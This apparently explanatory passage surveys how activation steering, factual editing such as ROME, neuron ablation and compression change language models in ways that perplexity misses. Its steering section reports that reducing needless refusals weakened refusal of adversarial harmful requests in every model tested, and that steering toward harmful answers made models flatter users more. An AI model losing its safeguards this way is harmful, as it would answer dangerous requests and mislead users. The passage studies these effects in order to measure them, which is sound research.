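Steering can leave a model's fluency and exam scores intact but change its behaviour in situations similar to the one researchers targeted. For example, a model steered to stop refusing harmless requests may also become easier to talk into answering harmful ones. Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes only the intended property, and general scores such as perplexity test only part of it.

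### What the early steering papers tested

Two papers from 2023 tested whether steering preserved model quality in ways that later work often copied. Turner and colleagues measured perplexity on web pages unrelated to weddings. They also tested factual recall by checking whether the word that completes a factual statement stayed among the model's most probable next tokens, and found little change. *Inference-Time Intervention* added truthfulness vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads and used loss and KL divergence on web text to limit the vectors' strength.

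These tests were sensible when it was unclear whether a model would still work after someone added a vector to its activations. They provide much less evidence about behaviours related to the one being steered. A vector for truthfulness might also make a model decline more questions or contradict users who are right, and ordinary web pages contain few exchanges of either kind.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) compared the checks used in twelve steering papers and benchmarks. Eight tested general quality, five through fluency or coherence and three through benchmark scores. Only two tested properties closely related to the target behaviour, and one of those did so only in part. None tested whether steering preserved those related properties on unusual or adversarial inputs.

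### Perplexity at different strengths and layers

Most steering methods have a strength setting, and researchers often choose it by increasing the strength until perplexity starts to climb. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, measured this curve for an intervention against toxic text. They had each model continue 2,000 prompts that tend to produce toxicity, and identified the toxic tokens by deleting one token at a time and rescoring the text with a classifier. For each toxic token, they calculated which change to the model's final activation would most increase that token's probability. They then summarised these changes by 1,024 directions. While the model runs, the intervention shrinks the activation $\mathbf{h}$ along those directions:

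$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \beta \mathbf{P}\mathbf{h}$$

Here $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{h}$ is the part of the activation that lies along the 1,024 directions, and $\beta$ is the strength. At $\beta = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\beta = 1$ that part disappears.

In Mistral-7B, toxicity fell steadily as the intervention strength $\beta$ increased. Reference-text perplexity on WikiText stayed near its normal level at low and moderate strengths, then rose sharply from about $\beta = 0.7$. Both results are averages over interventions at different layers. Toxicity fell most when the intervention acted on the last layer, and hardly at all when it acted on early layers.

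The paper contradicts itself on how perplexity depends on the layer. The main text reports perplexity below 10 at every layer and strength, but an appendix describes dramatic increases when a strong intervention is applied to early or middle layers. The appendix's account is more plausible, because the later layers then compute from a damaged activation.

For the main results, Singh and colleagues intervened at the last layer and chose a strength for each model. The table compares the models before and after the intervention. The last column shows average accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and reading.

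| Model | $\beta$ | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.5 | 50.39 → 31.39 | 7.71 → 9.19 | 69.6% → 70.0% |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 0.6 | 39.29 → 25.94 | 8.96 → 12.18 | 68.6% → 68.6% |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.3 | 50.89 → 36.21 | 13.35 → 15.31 | 55.4% → 55.3% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.1 | 54.25 → 53.93 | 30.01 → 30.16 | 43.3% → 43.3% |

At the strength chosen for Mistral-7B, perplexity is already 19% above normal, even though that strength lies in the supposedly flat part of the curve. For Mistral-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned version, the increase is 36%. The paper still concludes that toxicity fell without an increase in perplexity. A steep rise at high strengths can make a substantial earlier rise look flat on a plot, so it helps to also report the percentage increase at the chosen strength.

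Accuracy hardly changed here, so perplexity was the more sensitive measure. One likely reason is that shrinking part of the final activation brings the scores of different tokens closer together. This makes the model's predictions less confident, which raises perplexity, but the highest-scoring answer to a multiple-choice question often stays the same.

The GPT-2 Medium result probably arose because the intervention only rescaled the model's final activation. Singh and colleagues suggest instead that smaller models lack the capacity for this kind of control. GPT-2 Medium's activations have only 1,024 dimensions, so 1,024 independent directions cover the whole space, and the intervention at $\beta = 0.1$ amounts to multiplying the entire final activation by 0.9. That makes every prediction slightly less confident and leaves the most probable token unchanged. Perplexity stayed the same because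 the intervention did almost nothing, so an unchanged perplexity needs to come with evidence that the target behaviour changed.

### Whether the flat region is safe

A curve that starts flat is what we should expect from almost any smooth intervention. KL divergence from the original model is zero when the steering strength $\alpha$ is zero, and it can never be negative, so zero strength is the bottom of a valley. Near the bottom of a smooth valley the slope is close to zero, and for small strengths

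$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx c\,\alpha^2$$

where $c$ depends on the model, the vector and the text. Halving the strength cuts the divergence to a quarter. On text that followed the original model's predictions exactly, the expected rise in loss would have the same shape. Human text does not quite do this, so a real loss curve can slope slightly up or down at the start.

The probability of a particular behaviour usually has no such minimum at zero strength, so it can start to change immediately, roughly in proportion to the strength. In the invented example below, $c$ is 0.2, and the model refuses a certain kind of request 90% of the time without steering. Each unit of strength lowers the log-odds of refusal (the log of the ratio of the probability of refusing to the probability of answering) by 4.

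| Strength | Rise in perplexity | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 90% |
| 0.25 | 1.3% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 55% |
| 1 | 22% | 14% |

At a strength of 0.25, most readers would call perplexity unchanged, but the model answers more than twice as many of these requests. This helps a researcher who wants to reduce refusals without making the text noticeably worse. However, any other behaviour that depends on the steered direction can also change substantially while perplexity barely moves. A flat perplexity curve is good evidence that the model still predicts ordinary text well, but it doesn't rule out large side effects.

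### Steering against needless refusals

Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three parts:

- *General specificity* means that the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
- *Control specificity* means that it keeps properties closely related to the target, which they call control properties.
- *Robust specificity* means that it keeps those control properties when the inputs are unlike the training examples, including when someone is deliberately trying to mislead it.

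The main experiment concerns needless refusals. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the models also refuse some harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a request for instructions on making a realistic prop knife for a play. The steering is meant to make the model answer more of these harmless requests, and the control property is its refusal of harmful ones.

The study tested four instruction-tuned models with two to eight billion parameters, and five ways to find a steering direction from 256 training examples. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation for unwanted examples from the average for wanted ones. A linear probe uses the weights of a classifier that separates the two groups. A supervised steering vector is trained to make the desired responses more likely, and ReFT-r1 combines this training with a probe. Partial orthogonalisation finds separate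 directions for needless and justified refusals, subtracts some of what they share from the needless-refusal direction, and removes the result from the activations.

The experiment was a fair test of whether the methods could change only the targeted behaviour. Partial orthogonalisation protects justified refusals by design. For the other four methods, Goyal and Daumé added refusals of harmful requests to the examples of wanted behaviour. They also chose the steering strength that best separated compliance with harmless requests from compliance with harmful ones on a validation set.

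The researchers measured general ability with MMLU and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They computed perplexity from the model's own probabilities for its answers to everyday instructions, not from a reference text or a second model's probabilities. They left harmful requests out of this check because a model that always gives the same short refusal would seem very fluent. To measure safety, they used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to judge answers to harmful requests, both in plain form and within 25 adversarial prompts, for a total of 2,500 adversarial tests.

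The table gives the results for difference-in-means. The last two columns are the shares of answers judged safe.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Perplexity | Safe, plain requests | Safe, adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 55% → 48% | 3.84 → 3.88 | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 62% → 59% | 3.78 → 4.40 | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
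| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 49% → 50% | 3.92 → 3.84 | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 29% → 29% | 7.27 → 7.70 | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose by 1% while the share of safe answers to adversarial requests fell by half. Safety on adversarial requests fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. Results were similar without the examples of justified refusal, so including them had given little protection.

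The evidence that steering preserved general ability is good but less exact. Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score dropped 7 points, which was not statistically significant by the paper's test, but a test with 500 questions could easily miss a real loss of a few points.

Perplexity did reveal severe damage in one case. A supervised steering vector raised Qwen-2.5-7B's perplexity from 3.78 to 15.99 and lowered its MMLU score by 29 points and its GSM8K score by 17. But this combination had the smallest loss of adversarial safety, at 5 points, perhaps because the damaged model was also worse at giving harmful answers. Over the 20 combinations, the rank correlation between the rise in perplexity and the loss of adversarial safety was only about 0.2. Twenty combinations are too few to rule out a relationship, but perplexity would have been a poor guide for choosing the safest method.

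Part of the contrast between plain and adversarial requests may come from the percentage scale, because the same change in log-odds moves a safety score of 97% much less than one of 55%. In log-odds, Llama-3.1-8B's safety fell by 0.9 on plain requests and 1.2 on adversarial ones, and Llama-3.2-3B's fell by 1.0 and 1.2. Steering may therefore have weakened refusal in general in these two models, with most of the effect on plain requests hidden because the scores were close to 100%. This explanation doesn't fit Qwen and Gemma. Their log-odds fell by about 0.65 on adversarial requests, but on plain requests Qwen's fell by only 0.2 and Gemma's rose.

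To look for a cause, Goyal and Daumé plotted activations from one layer along the two directions in which they varied most. Harmful requests in adversarial form lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region would therefore affect the adversarial ones too. This explanation is plausible but not demonstrated, because a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the activation.

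### Steering towards the supplied text

The same paper tested a different target, and the result makes it less likely that the problem is limited to refusals. Models sometimes ignore a document in the prompt when it contradicts what they learned in training. Goyal and Daumé steered them to follow the document, and used their ability to answer from memory, without a document, as the control property. To test robustness, they supplied a document that was on the right topic but didn't answer the question. For example, one question was who won the American college basketball championship in 1994, and the document named the winner for 1996.

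Steering with difference-in-means made Llama-3.1-8B follow the contradicting document in 52% of cases, up from 35%. Its accuracy from memory went from 49% to 48%. It seemed to improve on general measures, as perplexity fell from 3.84 to 3.33 and MMLU rose from 55% to 62%. But when the prompt contained a distracting document, its accuracy fell from 46% to 25%. Accuracy with distractors fell by 10 to 25 points in all 20 combinations of model and method.

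A user who always supplies relevant documents might accept this trade-off. A system that searches for documents automatically will retrieve some irrelevant ones, and the steered model could then give more wrong answers than the original. The general scores are the same in both settings, so a developer can't use them to tell which situation applies.

### Side effects across seven areas

Goyal and Daumé chose their control properties in advance, so their results don't show how steering affects behaviour nobody expected it to change. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used five methods to steer Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to give more harmful answers, hallucinate less (make fewer false or unsupported statements) or show less bias. They then tested the steered models on a wider range of behaviour, using 17 datasets that cover seven areas, including reasoning,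 honesty, moral judgement and social behaviours such as flattering the user.

They summarise the side effects as entanglement:

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

The sum runs over the $n$ datasets outside the target area, and $y_d$ is the unsteered model's score on dataset $d$. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, their average change is zero but their entanglement is 10 points. Entanglement can still obscure a large change on a single dataset, because a 40-point fall on one of 16 datasets, with no change on the rest, also gives 10 points.

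Entanglement was below 2% for reasoning in every case. It was highest for social behaviours and moral and political judgements, at over 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and around 5% in the other two models. The worst deterioration in a social behaviour was 76%. Steering a model to answer harmful requests made it consistently more inclined to flatter users and prolong conversations.

Other side effects were hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Some side effects were welcome, such as when one method for increasing harmful answers made Llama and Qwen less likely to distort an opinion when asked to rephrase it.

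The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, so "reasoning" here means choosing the right option immediately. That is a narrower test than the one in which Sprejer and colleagues saw accuracy fall. The tests of social behaviour used only about 110 prompts each, so a change of a few points could be chance. Steering also caused many invalid answers to the political questions. Siu and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities of the two options, to avoid counting formatting failures as changes of opinion.

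Anthropic's 2024 study *Evaluating Feature Steering* had already found side effects in a larger commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues changed the values of SAE features related to social bias. Within a moderate range of steering strengths, the model kept its general abilities, but a feature chosen for one kind of bias could still shift its answers about another. Stronger steering also degraded its general abilities.

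### Why average text does not reveal these effects

The dilution described earlier makes rare situations hard to see in an average, but many of the situations in these tests do not occur in the reference text at all. WikiText consists of encyclopedia articles, with no users trying to get round a refusal and no assistant replies. Such exchanges therefore have no weight in the average, and adding more Wikipedia text would not change that.

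Sorting tokens by how much their loss changed doesn't help either, because the evaluation text doesn't contain the affected tokens. Splitting web pages by topic revealed the wedding vector's effect only because some of the pages were about weddings. To find a change in how a model handles adversarial requests, a researcher has to know that such requests matter and collect some.

KL divergence has the same limitation. Siu and colleagues used it to filter steering directions, rejecting any that changed the next-token distribution at the end of everyday instructions by more than 0.1 nats on average. Without the filter, side effects increased sharply in most cases, often more than doubling. In Gemma-2-2B, the filter rejected every direction that one method proposed for increasing harmful answers. But the entanglement of over 10% in Llama-3.1-8B came from directions that had passed the filter.

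The limitation comes more from the choice of text than from the log score. A researcher could pair adversarial requests with suitable refusals and measure how much steering lowers the probability of those refusals. This would also be a loss on a fixed text, would take as little computation as perplexity on WikiText, and could reveal the weakening directly. Goyal and Daumé, whose tests judged only the text the models generated, mention sequence probabilities as a possible extension. A change in the probability of one refusal would still be imperfect evidence, because the model could refuse in different words.

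### Whether side effects are small, dependent on the method or avoidable

A defender of steering could object that researchers who test for specific side effects will usually find some. The 76% figure is the largest side effect across 17 datasets, five methods and several models, so it is bound to be much worse than a typical one, and the averages are far lower. Siu and colleagues corrected their significance tests for the number of comparisons, but a statistically significant effect can still be too small to matter in a particular application.

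This is a fair reply to the extreme figures but a weaker one to Goyal and Daumé's results, where the effect was in the same direction in every combination. Its size varied, though. With a linear probe, Llama-3.2-3B's adversarial safety score fell by 8 points from 92%, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 30 points.

Side effects also depend on the method. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B against false statements about the world, one method also reduced contradictions of the supplied text, while another increased them. A side effect found with one vector may not occur with another for the same target, so it is risky to rely on someone else's safety check. No method was best in all the models, so a developer can't choose one just because it did well in a published comparison.

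The best evidence that side effects can be reduced comes from conditional steering, which intervenes only when the activations resemble those it is meant for. Siu and colleagues compared it with unconditional steering, both without the KL filter. For harmful answers, conditional steering was just as effective in all three models, and its side effects were closer to those of filtered steering. For hallucination, it was generally more effective than unconditional steering with or without the filter, and had only slightly more side effects than filtered steering. It did poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the everyday instructions used to set the threshold, so it intervened too often.

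Singh and colleagues had a similar result with toxicity. When they applied the intervention only where a classifier predicted a toxic token, Mistral-7B's toxicity fell to 28.60% and its perplexity was 8.58, compared with 31.39% and 9.19 when they always applied it. They did not test related behaviours, such as whether the model could still discuss or quote an insult when a user had a good reason to ask.

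Conditional steering doesn't remove the problem entirely. When Siu and colleagues used it to make Llama-3.1-8B contradict the supplied text less often, the model became more willing to answer harmful requests, much more biased and worse at moral questions. Developers could also include adversarial requests when choosing the vector or its strength, but Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not protect the model against new kinds of attack.

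## Factual edits and neuron removals that break a model

Some interventions damage almost every prediction a model makes, so measuring perplexity on even a few dozen sentences is enough to detect the damage. The clearest cases come from editing facts and ablating neurons. The side effects of steering are harder to detect this way because they rarely appear on ordinary text.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

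Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), one of the best-known editing methods, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where a model retrieves a fact, they ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which often stopped it from predicting the correct answer. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring one activation at a time to its noise-free value, and measured how much the correct answer's probability recovered. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. Much of this effect passed through the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each position separately.

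An MLP has two weight matrices, and ROME treats the second, $W$, as a memory. The vector that enters it is a key $k$, which identifies the subject, and the output $Wk$ is a value, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. To edit a fact, ROME computes the subject's key $k_*$, averaged over several random preceding texts, and searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix:

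$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text. The new matrix turns $k_*$ into exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $r\,(v_* - Wk_*)$, where

$$r = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

ROME uses $C$ to keep $r$ small for the keys of other subjects.

Meng and colleagues tested whether an edit succeeded, whether it carried over to paraphrases, and whether similar subjects kept their old answers. Their dataset, CounterFact, contains 21,919 false statements to insert. In GPT-2 XL, their editing method, ROME, succeeded on 100% of edits and 96.4% of paraphrases, while the score for similar subjects fell from 78.1% to 75.4%.

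These tests can miss general damage because each compares the probabilities of only two answers, the old one and the new one. A badly damaged model can give both almost no probability and still pass if the right one is higher. The paper also used a measure of repetition, on which ROME scored about the same as a constrained form of fine-tuning. But 15 volunteers who compared texts from the two methods tended to find ROME's less fluent, and Meng and colleagues concluded that their other metrics had missed some loss of fluency.

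### Collapse after a single edit

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured a model's perplexity on reference text after every edit. They used 50 sentences from web pages, news, books and Wikipedia, and counted a perplexity above 1,000 as collapse. They applied four editing methods to GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama2-7b, with edits from CounterFact and from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model.

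Of the four methods, only ROME caused collapses, and only on edits from CounterFact. 77 of these edits broke GPT-2-XL, 85 broke GPT-J and 21 broke Llama2-7b. The edits look harmless. One moved Arthur from Illinois to California, and another made IBM the creator of Minecraft.

The table compares each original model with its highest-perplexity edited copy. In PIQA, a model picks the more sensible of two solutions to a practical problem. In HellaSwag, it picks the best of four endings to a passage, and in LAMBADA, it predicts a passage's last word. Guessing would score 50% on PIQA, 25% on HellaSwag and about 0% on LAMBADA.

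| Model | Perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 68.39 → 179,838 | 70.8% → 52.7% | 40.0% → 25.7% | 44.6% → 0.0% |
| GPT-J | 50.34 → 184,391 | 75.4% → 51.9% | 49.5% → 26.2% | 61.4% → 0.0% |
| Llama2-7b | 37.25 → 7,751 | 78.5% → 50.9% | 57.1% → 26.1% | 68.1% → 0.1% |

In each model, fewer than 0.4% of CounterFact's edits caused a collapse. Collapses this rare would barely change an average over all edits, and Yang and colleagues suggest this is one reason earlier researchers missed them.

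The usual checks can also fail on individual edits where perplexity agrees with the task score. Changing the maker of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft raised GPT-2-XL's perplexity to 6,275 and lowered its PIQA score to 54.6%, yet the edited model got full marks on the standard test of unrelated facts. Changing Vanderbilt University's location from Nashville to Toronto left perplexity at 68.38 and PIQA at 70.8%, but that model scored zero on the same test.

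### Perplexity as an alarm

To test whether perplexity also reflects less extreme damage, Yang and colleagues produced 23 versions of each model. Twenty had perplexities spread as evenly as possible between the original value and 1,000, and three were near 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000. They used whichever editing method reached the required perplexity. For example, a single ROME edit raised Llama2-7b's perplexity to 9,613, while 18 rounds of constrained fine-tuning raised it to 97. They ran PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA on all the models, and three other tests on Llama2-7b. Higher perplexity correlated with lower scores on every task, and all the rank correlations were statistically significant.

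Yang and colleagues recommend perplexity for noticing drastic changes in an edited model, but say it is not a precise measure for comparing the abilities of different models. Their experiment used twenty evenly spaced perplexity levels up to 1,000. These are about 50 apart, so the first damaged version of Llama2-7b would have had more than twice the original perplexity. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about rises of 5% or 20%, which are typical of interventions that researchers describe as harmless.

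Perplexity needs a sensible threshold even when it is used only to warn of damage. In a second experiment, the researchers made 107 edits in a row to Llama2-7b, using either ordinary edits or the 107 that had each caused a collapse in at least one model. MEMIT, in the table below, extends ROME by spreading each change over several layers.

| Edits to Llama2-7b | Perplexity | PIQA | LAMBADA | Natural Questions |
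|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.25 | 78.5% | 68.1% | 18.6% |
| ROME, ordinary | 37.5 | 78.0% | 67.3% | 17.3% |
| MEMIT, ordinary | 99.8 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 1.2% |
| Constrained fine-tuning, ordinary | 2,170 | 57.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROME, collapse-causing | 1.19 × 10¹¹ | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Yang and colleagues describe MEMIT as preserving the model's abilities on ordinary edits, but it lowered the model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual questions, by more than 90%. Perplexity stayed far below the fixed threshold of 1,000, but it rose to 2.7 times the original model's value, so comparing the two values would have revealed the damage.

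### Why one edit can affect every prediction

The same group traced the collapses to a flaw in ROME's code (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*). The code used the averaged key in most of the update formula, but at one point in the denominator it used the key of the subject with no text before it. The two keys are normally similar, but in GPT-2-XL and GPT-J the first token of a prompt has a very unusual key, and nearly all the subjects that caused collapse were single words at the start of the prompt. In GPT-2-XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for these edits and 9.60 for ordinary ones.

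That error multiplies $r$ by more than 200. If an unrelated word had an $r$ of 0.01 in a normal edit, it would have an $r$ above 2 in this one, so its value would change more than the subject's value was supposed to. The model uses this matrix at every position in every text, and later layers build on the result, so the harm spreads beyond the edited fact.

Averaging does not dilute damage that affects nearly every token. Adding 5 nats to the loss on every token multiplies perplexity by 148, and Llama2-7b's rise in perplexity from 37 to 7,751 amounts to 5.3 nats per token on average. Fifty sentences are enough to detect such damage because nearly all of their roughly 1,100 words show it. If only one word in 500 were affected, the sample would contain about two affected words.

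Yang and colleagues corrected the formula to use the averaged key throughout. On the GPT-2-XL edits that had caused collapses, the highest perplexity was 70.71, compared with 68.77 for the unedited model. But only 5.19% of the edits succeeded, because the corrected program stored each fact under the averaged key, while the test prompts began with the subject and so produced the unusual key. When the researchers put random text before the prompts, every edit worked, though only 17% of paraphrases did. Perplexity correctly indicated that the model was undamaged, but it couldn't show that most of the edits had failed.

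*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) calls edits that make a model collapse "disabling edits" and distinguishes this sudden collapse from the gradual decline that researchers expect after many edits in a row. Correcting the formula prevents the sudden collapses but not necessarily the gradual decline.

### A few neurons that a model cannot do without

Removing neurons can break a model just as suddenly. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for "critical neurons" in 21 open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Their procedure has two stages:

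1. Add random noise to the model's input 100 times, and rank the neurons by how much their activations change on average.
2. Set the highest-ranked neurons to zero, adding one more at a time, until perplexity on a 30-token passage from Wikipedia has risen at least tenfold.

The search needed between 3 and 45 neurons, depending on the model.

| Model | Neurons ablated | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
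|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 → 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 → 22,400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 → 3,860,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 → 101 |

The search stops only when perplexity on the short passage is high, so the evidence of general damage comes from other texts and from tasks. Perplexity also rose enormously on C4, a collection of web pages. When Qin and colleagues instead ablated up to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in three large models, perplexity rose only gradually.

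The same three models, with 70 or 72 billion parameters, scored zero on seven benchmarks after losing their critical neurons. Two of the tests were very lenient: the programming test checked only whether a response contained something that looked like code, and one of the mathematics tests checked only for signs of working, such as arithmetic symbols or the word "therefore". Zeros on these tests are strong evidence that the models could no longer write anything usable, and Llama-3.3-70B answered simple questions with rows of backslashes. Random answers would have scored about 25% on a four-option science test, so a zero there means that the models had stopped giving answers in a recognisable form, but it does not establish whether they still had the knowledge.

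Ablating only some of the critical neurons did far less harm than ablating all of them. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has four, and its normal perplexity is 13.47. Ablating any one of them raised perplexity to 13.67 at most. Ablating three raised it to between 15.4 and 30.2, and ablating all four raised it to 386,563. Someone who tested the neurons one at a time would reasonably conclude that each was unimportant. Each perplexity measurement would be accurate, but adding up the individual increases would not predict the effect of removing all four.

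Most critical neurons are in the first and last layers, at the output of the MLP matrix that ROME edits. This output goes into the residual stream, so a large error there can spread to all later computation. Qin and colleagues propose that the matrix is an information bottleneck. Another possibility is that these neurons help produce massive activations, the enormous values that later layers often depend on. The researchers argue that the neurons aren't merely outliers in scale, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That test rules out rounding errors, but it doesn't rule out that the neurons have huge activations.

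### Damage from many edits that perplexity ranks badly

A later study of sequential editing supports Yang and colleagues' warning against using perplexity as a fine-grained measure. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits in a row to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured both perplexity and MMLU on the same edited models. Besides MEMIT, the study used AlphaEdit, which adds constraints meant to protect unrelated knowledge, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights. "Shuffled" means that each edit used the answer from another edit.

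| Editor | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.80 | 62.75% |
| MEMIT | 11.49 | 60.50% |
| MEMIT, shuffled | 14.65 | 28.25% |
| AlphaEdit, order C | 15.31 | 51.75% |
| LoRA, gentle settings | 28.96 | 62.75% |
| AlphaEdit, order A | 30.70 | 27.50% |
| LoRA, aggressive settings | 39.23 | 61.00% |
| AlphaEdit, order B | 1,766 | 24.50% |

A threshold of twice the normal perplexity would flag gentle LoRA, which answered as many MMLU questions correctly as the original model, but would miss shuffled MEMIT, which did little better than guessing. LoRA's perplexity may be high because training on a thousand short factual statements made ordinary prose less probable without removing much knowledge. The three AlphaEdit rows use the same 1,000 edits in different orders. Edit success stayed at 100% even in models that had fallen to chance on MMLU, so the usual editing tests were less useful than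 perplexity for detecting damage.

Anand mainly studied what a model does when a document in the prompt contradicts its memory. For each of 174 unedited facts that the model recalled well, Anand compared the log probability of the remembered answer with that of the document's answer. After editing, this difference varied less from case to case, and its size became a worse predictor of whether the model chose correctly. In a separate test, a search system supplied a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for every question. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% with gentle LoRA and to 45.4% with MEMIT.

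MEMIT had raised perplexity by 17% and lowered the MMLU score by about two points, and neither change suggests a loss of nearly 14 points with documents. Random changes to the weights did less harm to the model's judgement of its own choices than MEMIT did, even though they were severe enough to raise perplexity to 25.97 and cut MMLU to 37.25%. Perplexity rose in all the edited models, so it reflected some of the damage, but it was a poor indication of what kind of damage there was. The experiment was harsher than normal use because every question came with conflicting documents, and on a second model the size of the effect varied threefold with the order of the edits.

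A model can also pass a check early in a series of edits and fail it later. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) made 2,000 MEMIT edits to a Llama 3 model in 20 rounds of 100, and tested it after each round with GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rather than perplexity. Edit success and GLUE scores both held up in the early rounds, then collapsed after the tenth.

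Newer editing methods may avoid this. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes a method designed to make a series of edits equivalent to a single batch, and reports stable language understanding over 10,000 edits, measured by accuracy at classifying sentences as positive or negative (SST). That is good evidence that the model hasn't collapsed, but a model could lose much of its knowledge and still classify sentiment correctly. The edits themselves can also fail, even with methods designed for continuous use. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that, under an evaluation meant to reflect real use, all but two methods had near-zero success at generalising their edits after sequential editing.

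### Consequences of a changed fact

An edit can also succeed and leave the model working normally, yet make its facts inconsistent with each other. If an edit makes the model place Rome in France instead of Italy, the model should also place the Colosseum in France. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these implied changes ripple effects and introduces a benchmark of about 5,000 edits to test for them.

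Four of the six criteria in the RippleEdits benchmark concern facts that should change. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, for instance, Prince should also become that person's sibling, and the edit should still work when a question calls him Prince Roger Nelson. It should also change the answers to questions that need another step, such as what Prince's siblings do for a living or who the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are. The other two criteria concern facts that should stay the same, such as Prince's existing siblings and his mother.

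Cohen and colleagues tested three popular editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the target fact but did badly on most of the criteria. Stating the new fact in the prompt instead worked better. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that the two-step questions were the hardest and performance in related work fell further as the number of steps increased.

None of the six criteria uses perplexity, so these results alone do not show that the edited models had normal perplexity. The closest evidence comes from separate studies of ROME on GPT-2-XL. Over 1,000 ordinary CounterFact edits, Yang and colleagues found a maximum perplexity of 74.32, about 8% above the original. Meng and colleagues report that ROME's edits work in only one direction: changing the answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" does not change how the model completes sentences that start with the Space Needle, and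 correcting both takes two edits.

Perplexity would probably also favour the wrong outcome, because most test edits are false and the reference text describes the real world. If an edit moved Rome to France and the model updated every consequence, it would predict real sentences about Italy slightly worse. A model that still placed the Colosseum in Italy would have lower perplexity, even though it had failed the test. The same applies to true updates when the reference text is older than the change. The difference would usually be too small to notice, because few sentences in a general text depend on any one fact.

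Researchers also cannot rely on logic to predict which other facts an edit will affect. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that an edit was more likely to carry over to another fact when the two had similar gradients, meaning that training on either would change the weights in a similar direction. An edit can therefore change a logically unrelated fact but fail to update one that follows directly from it.

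## Pruned and quantized models with nearly unchanged perplexity

The simplest way to prune a model is to set the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. Other methods remove whole rows of weights or whole layers. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest value those bits can represent. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. Some methods round the activations too. Models are compressed for efficiency, but as with steering or editing, it is necessary to check whether the model still behaves like the original. Researchers have tested this for compressed models on a wide range of tasks.

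### Flips behind an unchanged accuracy

The usual standard for a compressed model is that its average test score stays close to the original's. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, instead compared the two models' answers one question at a time. A question counts as a flip if only one of the two models gets it right. Suppose that on 1,000 questions, compression turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right. Accuracy is unchanged, but 10% of the questions have flipped. In general, if a share $g$ of answers goes from wrong to right and a share $l$ goes from right to wrong, accuracy changes by $g - l$, while the flip rate is $g + l$.

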